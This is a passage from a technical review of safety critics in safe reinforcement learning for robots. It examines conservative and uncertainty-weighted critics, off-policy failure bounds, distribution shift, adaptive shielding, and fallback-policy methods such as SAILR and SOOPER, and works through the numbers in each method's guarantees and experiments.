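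The problem is hard because the data include irrelevant states; data from the reachable states alone would make it easy. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. A replay buffer contains only states that some policy has reached, so their other theorem, for data collected by actual policies, is more relevant to a safety critic. Under that theorem, the number of samples required grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage constant or the effective horizon. The bound is weak when coverage is very good. The exponential term is 4 at a coverage constant of 64 and about a million at 640.

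These theorems allow a valid upper bound on danger, but it has to be loose. If the same data could come from a world where the danger is 0.25 or one where it is 0.5, a bound valid in both must be at least 0.5. A conservative critic would then have to reject the uncertain path even in the world where the danger is 0.25 and the path is the better choice.

The lower bounds describe worst cases and do not apply to every problem. Foster and colleagues note that realizability and concentrability are enough if the same action in the same state always has the same result, as in a simulator without random disturbances. Complete recorded episodes can also contain information that is lost when the data are separate steps. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that complete episodes are sufficient under good coverage if every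 policy's value function is linear. The amount of data needed is then no longer exponential, but it can still be impractical. In the paper's bound for finding a near-optimal policy, the amount grows with the seventh power of the episode length, and for 500 steps that factor alone is about 8 × 10¹⁸.

As *A Tutorial* (2025) explains, an algorithm that keeps changing its policy has to evaluate each policy along the way. Errors can build up if the network cannot represent some of those policies' values, even if it can represent the value of one good policy. A safety critic that follows a policy through training has the same problem. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) separates the guarantees that do not require completeness from one that includes a term for violations of it.

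### Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated danger favors underestimates, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. The program of Bharadhwaj and colleagues may draw up to 100 actions at each step. Suppose all 100 have the same true danger, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The lowest estimate is then about 2.5σ too low on average, compared with 1.5σ for 10 candidates and 3.2σ for 1,000. If the true danger is 0.05 and σ is 0.02, the robot with 100 candidates takes an action with an estimated danger of about zero.

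When the actions differ in danger, choosing the one with the lowest estimate also makes the robot safer than choosing at random. Suppose the true dangers average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the critic's errors have the same standard deviation. The lowest of 100 estimates is then about 0.03. The true danger of that action is about 0.065, which is below average but more than twice the estimate.

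Real errors are correlated because a network gives similar estimates for similar actions. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.9, selection lowers the chosen estimate by about 0.8σ, compared with 2.5σ for independent errors. The shared part of the error affects all 100 candidates equally, so drawing more of them does not reduce it.

A designer could compensate by adding a margin to every estimate. If the errors are independent, a margin of 2.5σ makes the lowest estimate correct on average when all actions are equally dangerous, and a margin of 3.3σ keeps all 100 estimates above the truth 95% of the time. The reversed penalty does not provide such a margin, because its size does not depend on the critic's errors.

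### The original training runs

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks in 2020:

| Task | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| A point-shaped agent crosses a maze with traps | It spends 25 time steps in traps |
| A car crosses a similar maze | It spends 25 time steps in traps |
| A robot arm pushes an upright block to a goal | The block topples |
| A robot arm pushes a block to a goal within a boundary | The block's center crosses the boundary |
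| The Laikago walks as fast as possible | The robot falls |

On the Laikago task, every method started with a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

They compared their method with constrained policy optimization, ordinary trust-region learning, and a version of ordinary learning that subtracts 10 from the reward for each failure. A fourth comparison method had a safety critic made of 20 networks and used disagreement between them instead of the reversed penalty. Each result averages four training runs with different random seeds. The main text gives the limit χ as 0.03, but the appendix gives 0.05 for its fuller set of results.

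The conservative critic reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. Constrained policy optimization and the ensemble also reached a near-zero failure rate, but took longer. A lower χ led to fewer failures and slower learning, as intended.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the early failures at χ = 0 mainly to the critic's approximation error. They report that the average failure rate dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes, which is up to 250,000 time steps. The critic offers the least protection at the start, when it is untrained and the policy is also at its worst.

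Another experiment fits their explanation. Before training, they added 1,000 recorded steps to the car's replay buffer, each labeled safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap. This lowered the failure rate for every method, especially the conservative critic, which then had some examples of unsafe states from the beginning.

The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the screening of actions and the policy update may also have contributed. No comparison sets the penalty's weight α to zero while keeping everything else the same. The ensemble comparison comes closest, but it replaces the penalty with another source of pessimism. There were also only four runs. If two methods were equally safe, a given one would do better in all four paired runs with probability 1 in 16.

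### Two critics compared with a known answer

In most robot tasks, nobody knows the true danger of each state, so researchers can only count failures. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) compared critics on two simple control problems whose safe states can be calculated exactly.

In one problem, a particle has to stay between −1 and 1 on a line, and the controller can accelerate it by at most 1 in either direction. A particle moving right at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. At speed 1 it is therefore safe up to position 0.5, and beyond that no controller can keep it in bounds. In the other problem, a car moves at constant speed and can only steer, and the critic has to identify the states from which the car can reach a circular goal.

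Chen, Francis and colleagues trained a plain critic, like the one in SQRL, and a conservative critic with the reversed penalty. Both learned from steps taken by a random policy and estimated the danger under the best possible controller. Each critic was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unsafe state as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

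Over five training runs, the conservative critic did consistently worse than the plain one, which did reasonably well on the particle but not on the car. Chen and colleagues had tuned the settings of both critics. For the conservative critic, they tried values of α from 0.01 to 5 and selected 0.01, the value in that range that made it most like the plain critic.

The conservative critic overestimated danger, as intended. But the score depends only on how a critic ranks the states, so adding the same amount to every estimate would not change it. The lower score therefore means that the conservative critic was worse at separating safe states from unsafe ones. Judging by the penalty's formula, this may be because the penalty raised the estimates for what were, in this case, the safest actions available.

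This comparison is partly confounded because the two critics used different discount factors, 0.99 for the conservative critic and 0.9 for the plain one. It also tests only how well the critics learn from a fixed set of random steps. In the full method, the robot collects new data as its policy improves, which could correct some of the errors.

A third critic scored close to 1 on both problems. It learned from the distance to the boundary of the safe region and estimated how close the system would come to that boundary under the best controller. The distance gives it information at every step, whereas the other two critics learn only from failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but argue that measuring distances is often more practical than experiencing crashes. They also note that the underlying control theory gives hard safety guarantees, which their method loses when a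 neural network approximates the solution. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists the same loss as an open problem for safety proofs based on Lyapunov functions.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that the reversed penalty raises danger estimates too uniformly. If every nearby action looks dangerous, the critic gives the policy little information about which way to move. Their Uncertain Safety Critic applies the penalty mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high.

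They measure uncertainty from the gradient g, which describes how the critic's output for a state and action changes as each of its weights changes:

u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g

The sum runs over the steps in a training batch, and the small term δI keeps the calculation stable. The score u is high when an estimate depends on combinations of weights that the other steps in the batch barely constrain. The program multiplies the penalty by log(1 + u) and doubles it for steps whose predicted cost is above the batch average.

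The sign in the printed penalty formula may be a misprint. Minimizing the penalty as printed would raise the estimate for the recorded action and lower the estimates for randomly drawn alternatives, which is the reverse of what Bharadhwaj and colleagues do. The sign matters for an upper bound because a critic that lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions errs toward underestimating their probability of failure.

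After each critic update, the program selects the most uncertain steps in the buffer for refinement. For each one, it finds similar states and actions where the critic is confident, interpolates a cost from them, and moves the uncertain estimate towards it. This gives smoother estimates where data are sparse, but it assumes that danger changes gradually. Near the edge of a table, a confident low estimate on one side provides little information about the cost on the other.

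Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' cost maps with the true map in CarGoal2, a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. Lower numbers are better:

| Error in the cost map | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and unsafe areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Sharpness of hazard boundaries | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

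The slope matters because the policy update follows it to find safer actions. The conservative critic had the largest slope error, more than three times the plain critic's, but it separated safe and unsafe areas best. Bethell and colleagues highlight a reduction in slope error of about 83%, measured relative to the plain critic.

They also trained agents on six tasks, each with a limit on the average cost per episode. The table gives the mean cost, with the mean reward in brackets:

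| Task | Cost limit | No safety critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.05 (6.57) | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.36 (8.74) | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 9.50 (6.20) | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 10.30 (7.51) | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |
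| FetchReach | 5 | 8.19 (−4.36) | 3.18 (1.98) | 3.91 (−1.53) | 3.20 (3.92) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 (5.71) | 0.32 (3.19) | 2.71 (4.13) | 0.20 (3.76) |

In the CarButton tasks, a car has to press buttons among hazards. FetchReach uses a robot arm, and HalfCheetah is a running robot with a speed limit.

The conservative critic exceeded the cost limit on five of the six tasks, and the uncertain and plain critics each exceeded it on four. Without the refinement step, the uncertain critic exceeded it on five. The full uncertain critic's main advantage was in reward, where it beat the other three methods on four tasks.

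In the results of Bethell and colleagues, the plain critic had the lower cost on four tasks, although they write that conservative critics lower costs further. On CarButton2 and HalfCheetah, the agent with the conservative critic earned more reward and incurred more cost than the one with the plain critic, so it behaved less cautiously. The penalty may have damaged the critic's ranking of actions, as in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

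Many of the differences between the critics' costs are small compared with the variation in the results. On CarGoal1, the three critics' mean costs differ by at most 0.07, while the reported spreads are between 0.33 and 0.39. On CarButton2, the plain critic's cost was 4.04 with a spread of 4.46. Bethell and colleagues do not state how many training runs they averaged or what the spread measures.

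These results do not test Theorem 1 directly, so exceeding a cost limit here does not refute it. They are mean costs over episodes in which an agent can incur cost repeatedly, whereas the theorem is about a failure that ends the episode. The base algorithm is also different, since DDPG learns a deterministic policy and has no trust region. Two deterministic policies have the maximum total variation distance of 1 in every state where they disagree, so the theorem's allowance for a small policy change does not apply.

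A direct test would freeze the policy after an update and compare the critic's estimates with the failure rate in fresh episodes, separately for the actions that passed the safety check. If the failure probability is near 0.03, measuring that rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 1,100 episodes. Running that many in a simulator is practical for a sample of updates, but neither the original experiments nor those with the Uncertain Safety Critic include such a test.

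## Distribution shift between the data and the policy in use

A critic can be accurate on its replay buffer and still be wrong for the current policy, because the buffer contains situations that earlier policies got into. The current policy may act differently in familiar states, such as by taking long strides more often, and those actions may lead it into states that earlier policies rarely visited. The dynamics (how a state and an action produce the next state) may also change when an engineer moves a policy from a simulator to a physical robot, a joint wears, or rain makes the floor slippery.

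| What changes | What a proof must bound | Can old data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in familiar states | The ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each action | Yes, if the old probabilities are on record |
| States the policy reaches | The ratio of how often the two policies visit each state | Only partly, and only for states in the data |
| Dynamics | The difference between the old and new chances of each next state | No. This takes data from the new conditions or an assumed limit |

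Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* that an engineer often has both policies and can calculate the action ratios directly. The state ratios are much harder to find because they also depend on the dynamics, which the engineer usually doesn't know.

### The density ratio

Let d(s, a) be the share of time steps in which a policy is in state s and takes action a. The density ratio compares the new policy's share with the share in the old data:

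w(s, a) = d_new(s, a) / d_old(s, a)

If "error" means the size of the critic's error, then

E_new[error] = E_old[w · error] ≤ C · E_old[error]

C, called the coverage or concentrability coefficient, is the largest value of w over all states and actions. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses this definition for learning with cost limits.

Suppose a robot was stumbling in 0.2% of the time steps in the old data. The critic rates stumbling states at 0.1 when their true danger is 0.6, and it is exact everywhere else. Its average error on the old data is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001. The new policy walks faster and stumbles in 20% of its time steps, so the average error becomes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Testing the critic on more steps from the old policies would still give an error of 0.001.

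If the 0.001 is a one-step error, the possible error rises from 0.1 to 10, because one-step errors can grow a hundredfold at γ = 0.99. An error of 10 makes the bound vacuous.

If the old data contain no steps from some region, d_old is zero there and the ratio is infinite. The critic could be completely wrong in that region without affecting its error on the data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if the coefficient for the best policy is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement over the policy that collected the data.

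A bound on failure probability can remain valid when the ratio is infinite if it counts every unrecorded state as a certain fall. But if the new policy enters such states in 5% of its episodes, the bound is at least 0.05, which exceeds a limit of 0.03. The same problem can occur with a finite ratio when the buffer is small. If a region accounts for one in a million of the old policy's steps, a buffer of 100,000 independent steps has about a 90% chance of containing no steps from that region.

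*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes covering a single policy from covering all policies, and the latter requires data on every state and action. A safety critic needs a level of coverage between these two, because its data must cover each policy that training produces. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the coverage coefficient for the best policy can't be calculated exactly, because that policy is unknown, and suggests approximate checks such as estimated density ratios. During training, an engineer knows the next policy but not which states it will visit.

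### Bounding a new policy's failure rate from old episodes

Importance weighting does without a critic. It counts some recorded episodes more heavily than others, so that on average they represent what the new policy would do. The weight of an episode is the product of its action ratios:

W = Π π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

An episode's probability also depends on the starting state and the dynamics, but these factors are the same for both policies, so they cancel. Suppose the old policy takes a long stride 10% of the time and the new one 15%. An episode with one such choice has a weight of 1.5 if the robot took the long stride and 0.94 if it took the short step. The weights average 1, and the weighted share of episodes with a fall is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's failure probability.

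*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses weighted episodes to compute a lower bound on a policy's average score at a chosen confidence level. To get an upper bound on the probability of failure, an engineer can score each episode 1 if the robot stayed up and 0 if it fell, compute the lower bound on the average score, and subtract it from 1.

Bounding success instead of failure matters because a few episodes can have very large weights. Standard inequalities depend on the largest possible weight, even if it never occurs. Thomas and colleagues replace every weighted score above a threshold with the threshold itself. They choose the threshold using a twentieth of the episodes and calculate the bound from the rest. Capping the scores can only lower their average, so a lower bound on success remains valid. If the scores measured falls instead, capping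 them could make the risk look lower than it is.

Whether one estimates the success rate or the failure rate also matters when the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. The data then lack some of the new policy's successes, so the estimated success rate is too low on average, which is safe. A direct estimate of the failure rate would also be too low, which is dangerous. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound holds in this case.

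They tested the method on a simple version of the mountain-car problem, in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley. They had 100,000 episodes of 20 steps, with scores between 0 and 1. The average weighted score was 0.191. The largest possible weighted score was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316. From the same data, four methods gave these 95% lower bounds:

| Method | Lower bound |
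|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are vacuous because no score can be negative. Even the best bound is 0.037 below the average, and a gap of that size would exceed the walking robot's entire limit of 0.03.

In a simulated advertising task, again with 20 steps, the new policy's true rate was about 0.086 clicks per visitor and the old policy's was 0.0765. With 2 million episodes from the old policy, the lower bound on the new policy's rate was 0.077, just high enough to establish an improvement.

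Calculating the weights requires the probability that the old program executed each action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' program rejects sampled actions that look dangerous, which changes these probabilities, so weights calculated from the policy alone would be wrong.

Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) describes an algorithm that returns a policy below a chosen performance limit with probability at most ω. The paper stated that the error probability over k rounds was at most 2ω, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kω. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) presents Dejavu, a method that keeps one guarantee over an unlimited number of deployments. It divides the allowed error probability among the tests, and when a policy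 passes, that test's share becomes available for later tests.

### How a ratio of 1.1 ruins the bound

Even if no action ratio exceeds 1.1, an episode's weight can reach 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10²⁰, over 500 steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an error bound for the weighted estimate that grows with √(C_A^H / n), where C_A is the largest action ratio, H the number of steps and n the number of episodes. With these numbers, reducing the bound to 0.01 requires on the order of 10²⁵ episodes.

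The worst case can occur, for example, if the old policy takes a short step with probability 10/11 at every time step and the new policy always takes one. The ratio of new to old probability is then 1.1 for a short step and 0 for a long stride, so an old episode has nonzero weight only if all 500 of its steps are short, which has a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰. Every recorded episode will almost certainly have weight 0, which gives a lower bound of 0 on success and an upper bound of 1 on failure.

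A milder change in policy can have the same largest ratio. If the old policy chooses evenly between two actions and the new one chooses them 55% and 45% of the time, the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9. The mean squared weight after 500 steps is then 1.01^500, or about 145, so roughly 145 old episodes give as much information as one episode of the new policy. If an episode's weight is unrelated to whether it ends in a fall, estimating a failure probability near 3% to within one percentage point takes about 160,000 old episodes or 1,100 new ones, and a guaranteed bound would take even more.

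Trust regions don't make reweighting old episodes practical at the settings Bharadhwaj and colleagues used. Suppose the policy adds normally distributed noise to its commands, and an update reaches the divergence limit of 0.01 in every state. The mean squared weight over 500 steps is then about 22,000, so 100,000 old episodes give an estimate about as precise as five new ones would. Jiang and Xie note that the weights stay manageable if the largest per-step ratio is about 1 + 1/H, where H is the number of steps. For 500 steps that ratio is 1.002, which compounds to about 2.7. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concluded that tight bounds of this kind need too much data for fields such as robotics.

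### Per-step and marginalised weights

Much of the need for data comes from weighting whole sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie give an example with a single state and two actions, which the old policy chooses with equal probability. A moderate amount of data is enough to evaluate any policy in this example. But for a policy that always takes the same action, the weight of a matching episode doubles with every step.

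Per-step weights reduce the problem for early signals. They multiply a signal at time t only by the ratios up to t, since later actions could not have affected it. If each ratio is at most 1.1, a signal at step 20 has a weight of at most 6.7. This helps when signals recur during an episode, as when an agent spends time in a trap, but not when a fall ends the episode, because then there are no later actions to leave out.

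Marginalised weights go further by treating each time step separately. Liu and colleagues weight a recorded step by

d_new(s)/d_old(s) × π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)

The first factor is the density ratio for states, and the second is a single action ratio, so ratios are not multiplied across time steps. In one example, an agent moves around a ring of states. The old policy usually moves clockwise, and the new one moves counterclockwise with the same probability. The variance of whole-episode weights grows exponentially with episode length. But in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is 1 and only the single action ratio remains. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that the coverage coefficient for single steps is always smaller than the one for whole sequences, and that the difference can be exponential.

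The state ratio must be estimated, however. Liu and colleagues use the fact that a policy's visits to a state must equal its arrivals from other states plus the episodes that start there. They train one function to output the ratio and a second to find states where this equality fails. The method assumes that the old policy visits every state with some probability, so it cannot fill gaps in coverage.

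It also brings back function approximation error. Liu and colleagues can bound the error in the final estimate if the set of functions searched includes the new policy's true value function, which is another realizability assumption. At γ = 0.99, an error in the average failure signal per step also grows a hundredfold, so even small errors matter. Conformal methods, which calibrate error ranges on held-out data, have a similar weakness. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), errors in the estimated weights make the ranges less reliable.

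### When the dynamics change

All these weights assume that the dynamics stay the same. If the floor becomes slippery, the old and new chances of each next state no longer cancel, and records from dry floors do not contain the new chances. Suppose that for every state and action, the two next-state distributions differ by at most η (eta) in total variation. Over a 500-step episode the differences add up to at most 500η, so for a fixed policy

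V_real ≤ V_simulator + 500η

To keep the change in failure probability below 0.01, η must be at most 0.00002. Total variation distance is also very strict. It equals 1 if a simulator without random noise places the robot's foot a millimetre away from where it really lands. Many methods therefore measure the distance between predicted and actual states instead, and assume that danger changes gradually with that distance.

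A common alternative is domain randomization, which trains a policy in many simulators with different friction, masses and other properties. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim of domain randomization as making the training range broad enough to include the real world. Robust reinforcement learning instead trains a policy for the worst dynamics in a set the designer specifies in advance. Its guarantee depends on the real dynamics being in that set.

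*SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which a policy trained with domain randomization exceeds its real cost limit even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment. If a policy reaches the cost limit in simulation, even a small mismatch can push it over the limit in reality. SPiDR adds a pessimistic term to the cost during training, but *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) argues that this can become too conservative and hinder learning when the range of possible dynamics is wide.

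### An adaptive shield for hidden parameters

Another approach is to measure the dynamics while the robot runs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) considers robots whose gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping change between episodes but stay fixed within each episode. The agent does not observe these parameters.

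The function encoder predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the outputs of several networks, which are trained in advance on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. During a new episode, the program finds the weights that best fit the recent steps. These weights describe the current dynamics, and the policy receives them as extra inputs.

Near a hazard, the shield draws several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. For each action, it subtracts the required safe distance and a margin for prediction error from the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin is calculated from recent errors and is meant to cover 98% of them. The shield then picks at random among the top-ranked actions with a positive result. If no result is positive, it takes the action with the highest one.

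Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of time steps with a violation is at most

p + ε̄ · (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε̄ is the long-run probability that no action passes the check. The proof assumes that the margin achieves p and that the program finds a safe action whenever one exists. It does not limit ε̄, and the bound equals 1 when ε̄ is 1.

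Even with ε̄ at zero, the target of p = 0.02 allows 10 violations on average in a 500-step episode. Keeping the expected count below 0.03 would require p below 0.00006. Estimating a margin that errors exceed this rarely takes more than 16,000 recorded errors, far more than one episode provides. The shield also applies no such margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, when it is still collecting errors and has the least data on the new dynamics.

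The experiments used two simulated robots, each with four tasks. In training, the hidden parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and most tasks also had extra hazards. Kwon and colleagues report that the shield, combined with a training penalty for actions with high long-term cost, gave a consistently good balance of reward and safety under these shifts. The comparison algorithms received the true parameters, while the shielded agent had to infer them.

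Their detailed results from the training range are less consistent. The shield's effect varied with the number of actions it considered at each step:

| Actions considered | Tasks with fewer violations than the base algorithm (out of 8) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 7 |

Kwon and colleagues attribute this mainly to high prediction errors, which can make the shield rank actions wrongly. The violation rate ranged from 0.5% to 2.7% of time steps and sometimes exceeded the 2% target. The theorem allows rates above the target when no action passes the check.

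Giving the policy the new parameters does not solve the problem either. Kwon and colleagues trained policies with six existing safe-learning algorithms, once with fixed parameters and again with parameters that varied but were given to the policy. For one robot, total cost during training rose from 18.0 with fixed parameters to 38.4 with varying ones.

### Shift tests of the receding-horizon critic

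Ju and colleagues trained their four-legged robot's receding-horizon critic, which predicts half a second ahead, on flat ground with randomized dynamics. They then tested it under conditions absent from training, with random errors added to the robot's actions or sudden pushes to its body, on both flat and uneven ground.

An ordinary policy trained with domain randomization failed quickly as action errors became more frequent. Adding a filter based on the critic gave the highest success rates, better than a one-step lookahead filter. Disagreement among the critics also rose in unfamiliar conditions, so it gave some warning of the shift.

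Ju and colleagues compared two versions of the critic. A state-only critic rates states, so the filter needs a nominal model, here the standard simulator, to predict where each action will lead. A state-action critic rates the action directly and learns its effects from recorded steps. Under pushes, particularly on uneven ground, the state-only version did clearly worse because the nominal model no longer matched the robot's motion. In one episode, the model predicted that safety would drop to about 0.5, but the rating of the state the robot reached stayed close to 1, so the filter made unnecessary corrections. Ju and colleagues note that the opposite error could make the filter miss a real fall.

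The state-action critic did worse than the state-only critic when action errors were frequent. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the state-action critic's direct dependence on the action.

The state-action critic also missed more unsafe episodes under distribution shift. When the robot was pushed, the critic rated 8% of unsafe episodes on flat ground as safe, and 17.6% on uneven ground. A predictor modelled on SafeFall, a method for detecting humanoid falls, missed 16.8% and 24.8% respectively. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 60% for both predictors, which is inconsistent with these error rates, so the rates are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the critic fails. All the tests were in simulation, and Ju and colleagues leave fine-tuning the critic on real-world data to future work.

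## Calibrated models with a safe fallback policy

A safety critic that follows a learning policy has to estimate the danger of each new policy before that policy has run. Other methods estimate the danger of a fixed fallback policy, which the engineer supplies and which is already known to be safe, such as a slow, careful gait. The learning policy controls the robot while the fallback could still take over safely, and the program switches to the fallback before a safe takeover becomes impossible.

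The critic then only has to estimate how likely the robot is to fall if it takes one proposed action and walks carefully afterwards. This probability does not depend on the policy being learned, so the same critic can be used throughout training.

### Intervening when an action adds danger

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced a method of this kind called SAILR. When the learning policy proposes an action, the program calculates the action's advantage over the fallback policy:

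A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, fallback)

Q(s, a) is the estimated failure probability if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the fallback policy. Q(s, fallback) is the estimate if the fallback policy also chooses the first action. If the advantage, Q(s, a) − Q(s, fallback), exceeds a threshold τ, the robot takes the fallback policy's action instead of a.

Suppose that, from the current state, the failure probability is 0.010 with the careful gait and 0.013 with a long stride followed by the careful gait. The stride's advantage is the difference, 0.003. If the robot has already tripped and will fall with probability 0.9 whatever it does, every action has an advantage near zero, so the learning policy stays in control. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead compare the failure probability itself with a threshold, which would reject every action in that state. Wagener and colleagues consider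 such rules overly conservative.

An intervention rule is admissible if its critic's estimates lie between 0 and γ and satisfy, for every safe state and every action,

Q(s, a) + e ≥ C(s) + γ · E[Q(s′, fallback)]

The number e is the most an estimate may fall below its own Bellman target. As before, these one-step errors can make an estimate too low by up to e/(1 − γ).

The safety inequality for the combined policy, meaning the learning policy with the fallback policy stepping in, is

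V_combined ≤ Q(start, fallback) + min(e + τ, 2γ)/(1 − γ)

The proof uses the identity between advantages and failure probability. If the critic is exact, every action that passes the check has an advantage of at most τ, and the fallback policy's actions have an average advantage of zero. The average advantage is therefore at most τ in every state, so this inequality, unlike the trust-region bound, needs no allowance for the robot visiting new states.

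The inequality also holds for any learning policy. If the critic is admissible, the inequality covers all of training at once, so the engineer does not have to divide ω among the updates.

The critic still has to be very accurate. Suppose γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.03, and the estimate for the fallback policy at the start is 0.01. Then e + τ can be at most 0.0002. Wagener and colleagues show that using a critic that differs from an admissible one by up to D adds (1 + γ)D to e. Even with τ = 0, the critic must therefore be within about 0.0001 of an admissible one in every state.

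SAILR also trains a policy that can run without the fallback. During learning, SAILR ends the episode at each intervention and gives a reward of −1, so an ordinary learning algorithm finds policies that avoid interventions. If the final policy scores within ε of the best possible on this modified task, removing the fallback raises the bound on failure by at most ε.

Interventions can reduce reward. If the best policy would trigger an intervention with a discounted probability of 0.1, the theorem allows a loss of up to 20 points on a scale whose maximum is 100.

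### Error ranges for the dynamics

Admissibility requires an inequality to hold in every safe state, but training a network on recorded steps only makes its errors small on average. A calibrated model of the dynamics can supply a bound for states that the robot has not visited. The model assumes that

next state = f(s, a) + noise

where f is unknown. Gaussian-process regression predicts f from the recorded steps and attaches a standard deviation σ(s, a) to each prediction. The standard deviation is small near recorded steps and grows away from them. The confidence set contains every function that stays within z standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. If the true dynamics belong to this set, the most dangerous member gives an upper bound on the true danger, however improbable that member is. (Bayesian methods would weight it by its probability.)

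Vignola and colleagues use the multiplier

z = B + √(2 · (I + 1 + ln(d/ω)))

Here d is the number of state variables, and I is the information gain, which measures how much the recorded steps could have reduced the model's uncertainty. B is an assumed bound on the complexity of f. With probability at least 1 − ω, the range contains the true dynamics for every state, action and episode at once.

For four state variables, B = 2 and 95% confidence, z is at least 5.3, and 7.5 when I = 10. The usual interval of two standard deviations would be much too narrow, because it is meant for a single prediction and this claim covers all predictions at once.

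### SOOPER and its running budget

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine a calibrated model with a fallback policy in a method called SOOPER. The pessimistic cost value of the fallback policy is its expected discounted cost under the worst model in the confidence set:

V_worst(s) = max over plausible f of E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, which could be a failure signal or the force of a collision. Searching through all plausible models is impractical, so SOOPER simulates only the model's best guess and adds a penalty for uncertainty to each step's cost:

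penalized cost = c(s, a) + λ · ‖σ(s, a)‖

The double bars combine the standard deviations of the state variables into one number. Wendl and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the resulting value at least as high as the worst case. An ordinary critic can learn this value from simulated steps.

Their formula for λ is

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d) · z/σ_w

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise and C is the larger of the maximum cost and a constant of the Gaussian process. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, z = 7.5 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is about 22,000. Keeping the total penalty below 0.01 then requires a model uncertainty of at most about 4.5 billionths along the fallback policy's path. Even if every recorded step were in the same place, reaching that precision would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. With far fewer, every action early in an episode would fail the check, and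 the robot would simply follow the fallback policy.

During an episode, the program keeps a running total of the discounted costs so far. Before each action it calculates

Φ = cost so far + γᵗ · Q_worst(s, a)

Q_worst is the penalized cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy. If Φ is below the limit χ, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy. For example, with a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the robot would take an action whose discounted future cost is 3 (a total of 9) but not one whose discounted future cost is 5 (a total of 11).

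SOOPER's Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − ω, this rule keeps the expected discounted cost within χ in every episode. When the dynamics have no noise, the argument is simply that each accepted action leaves enough of the budget for the fallback policy to finish the episode.

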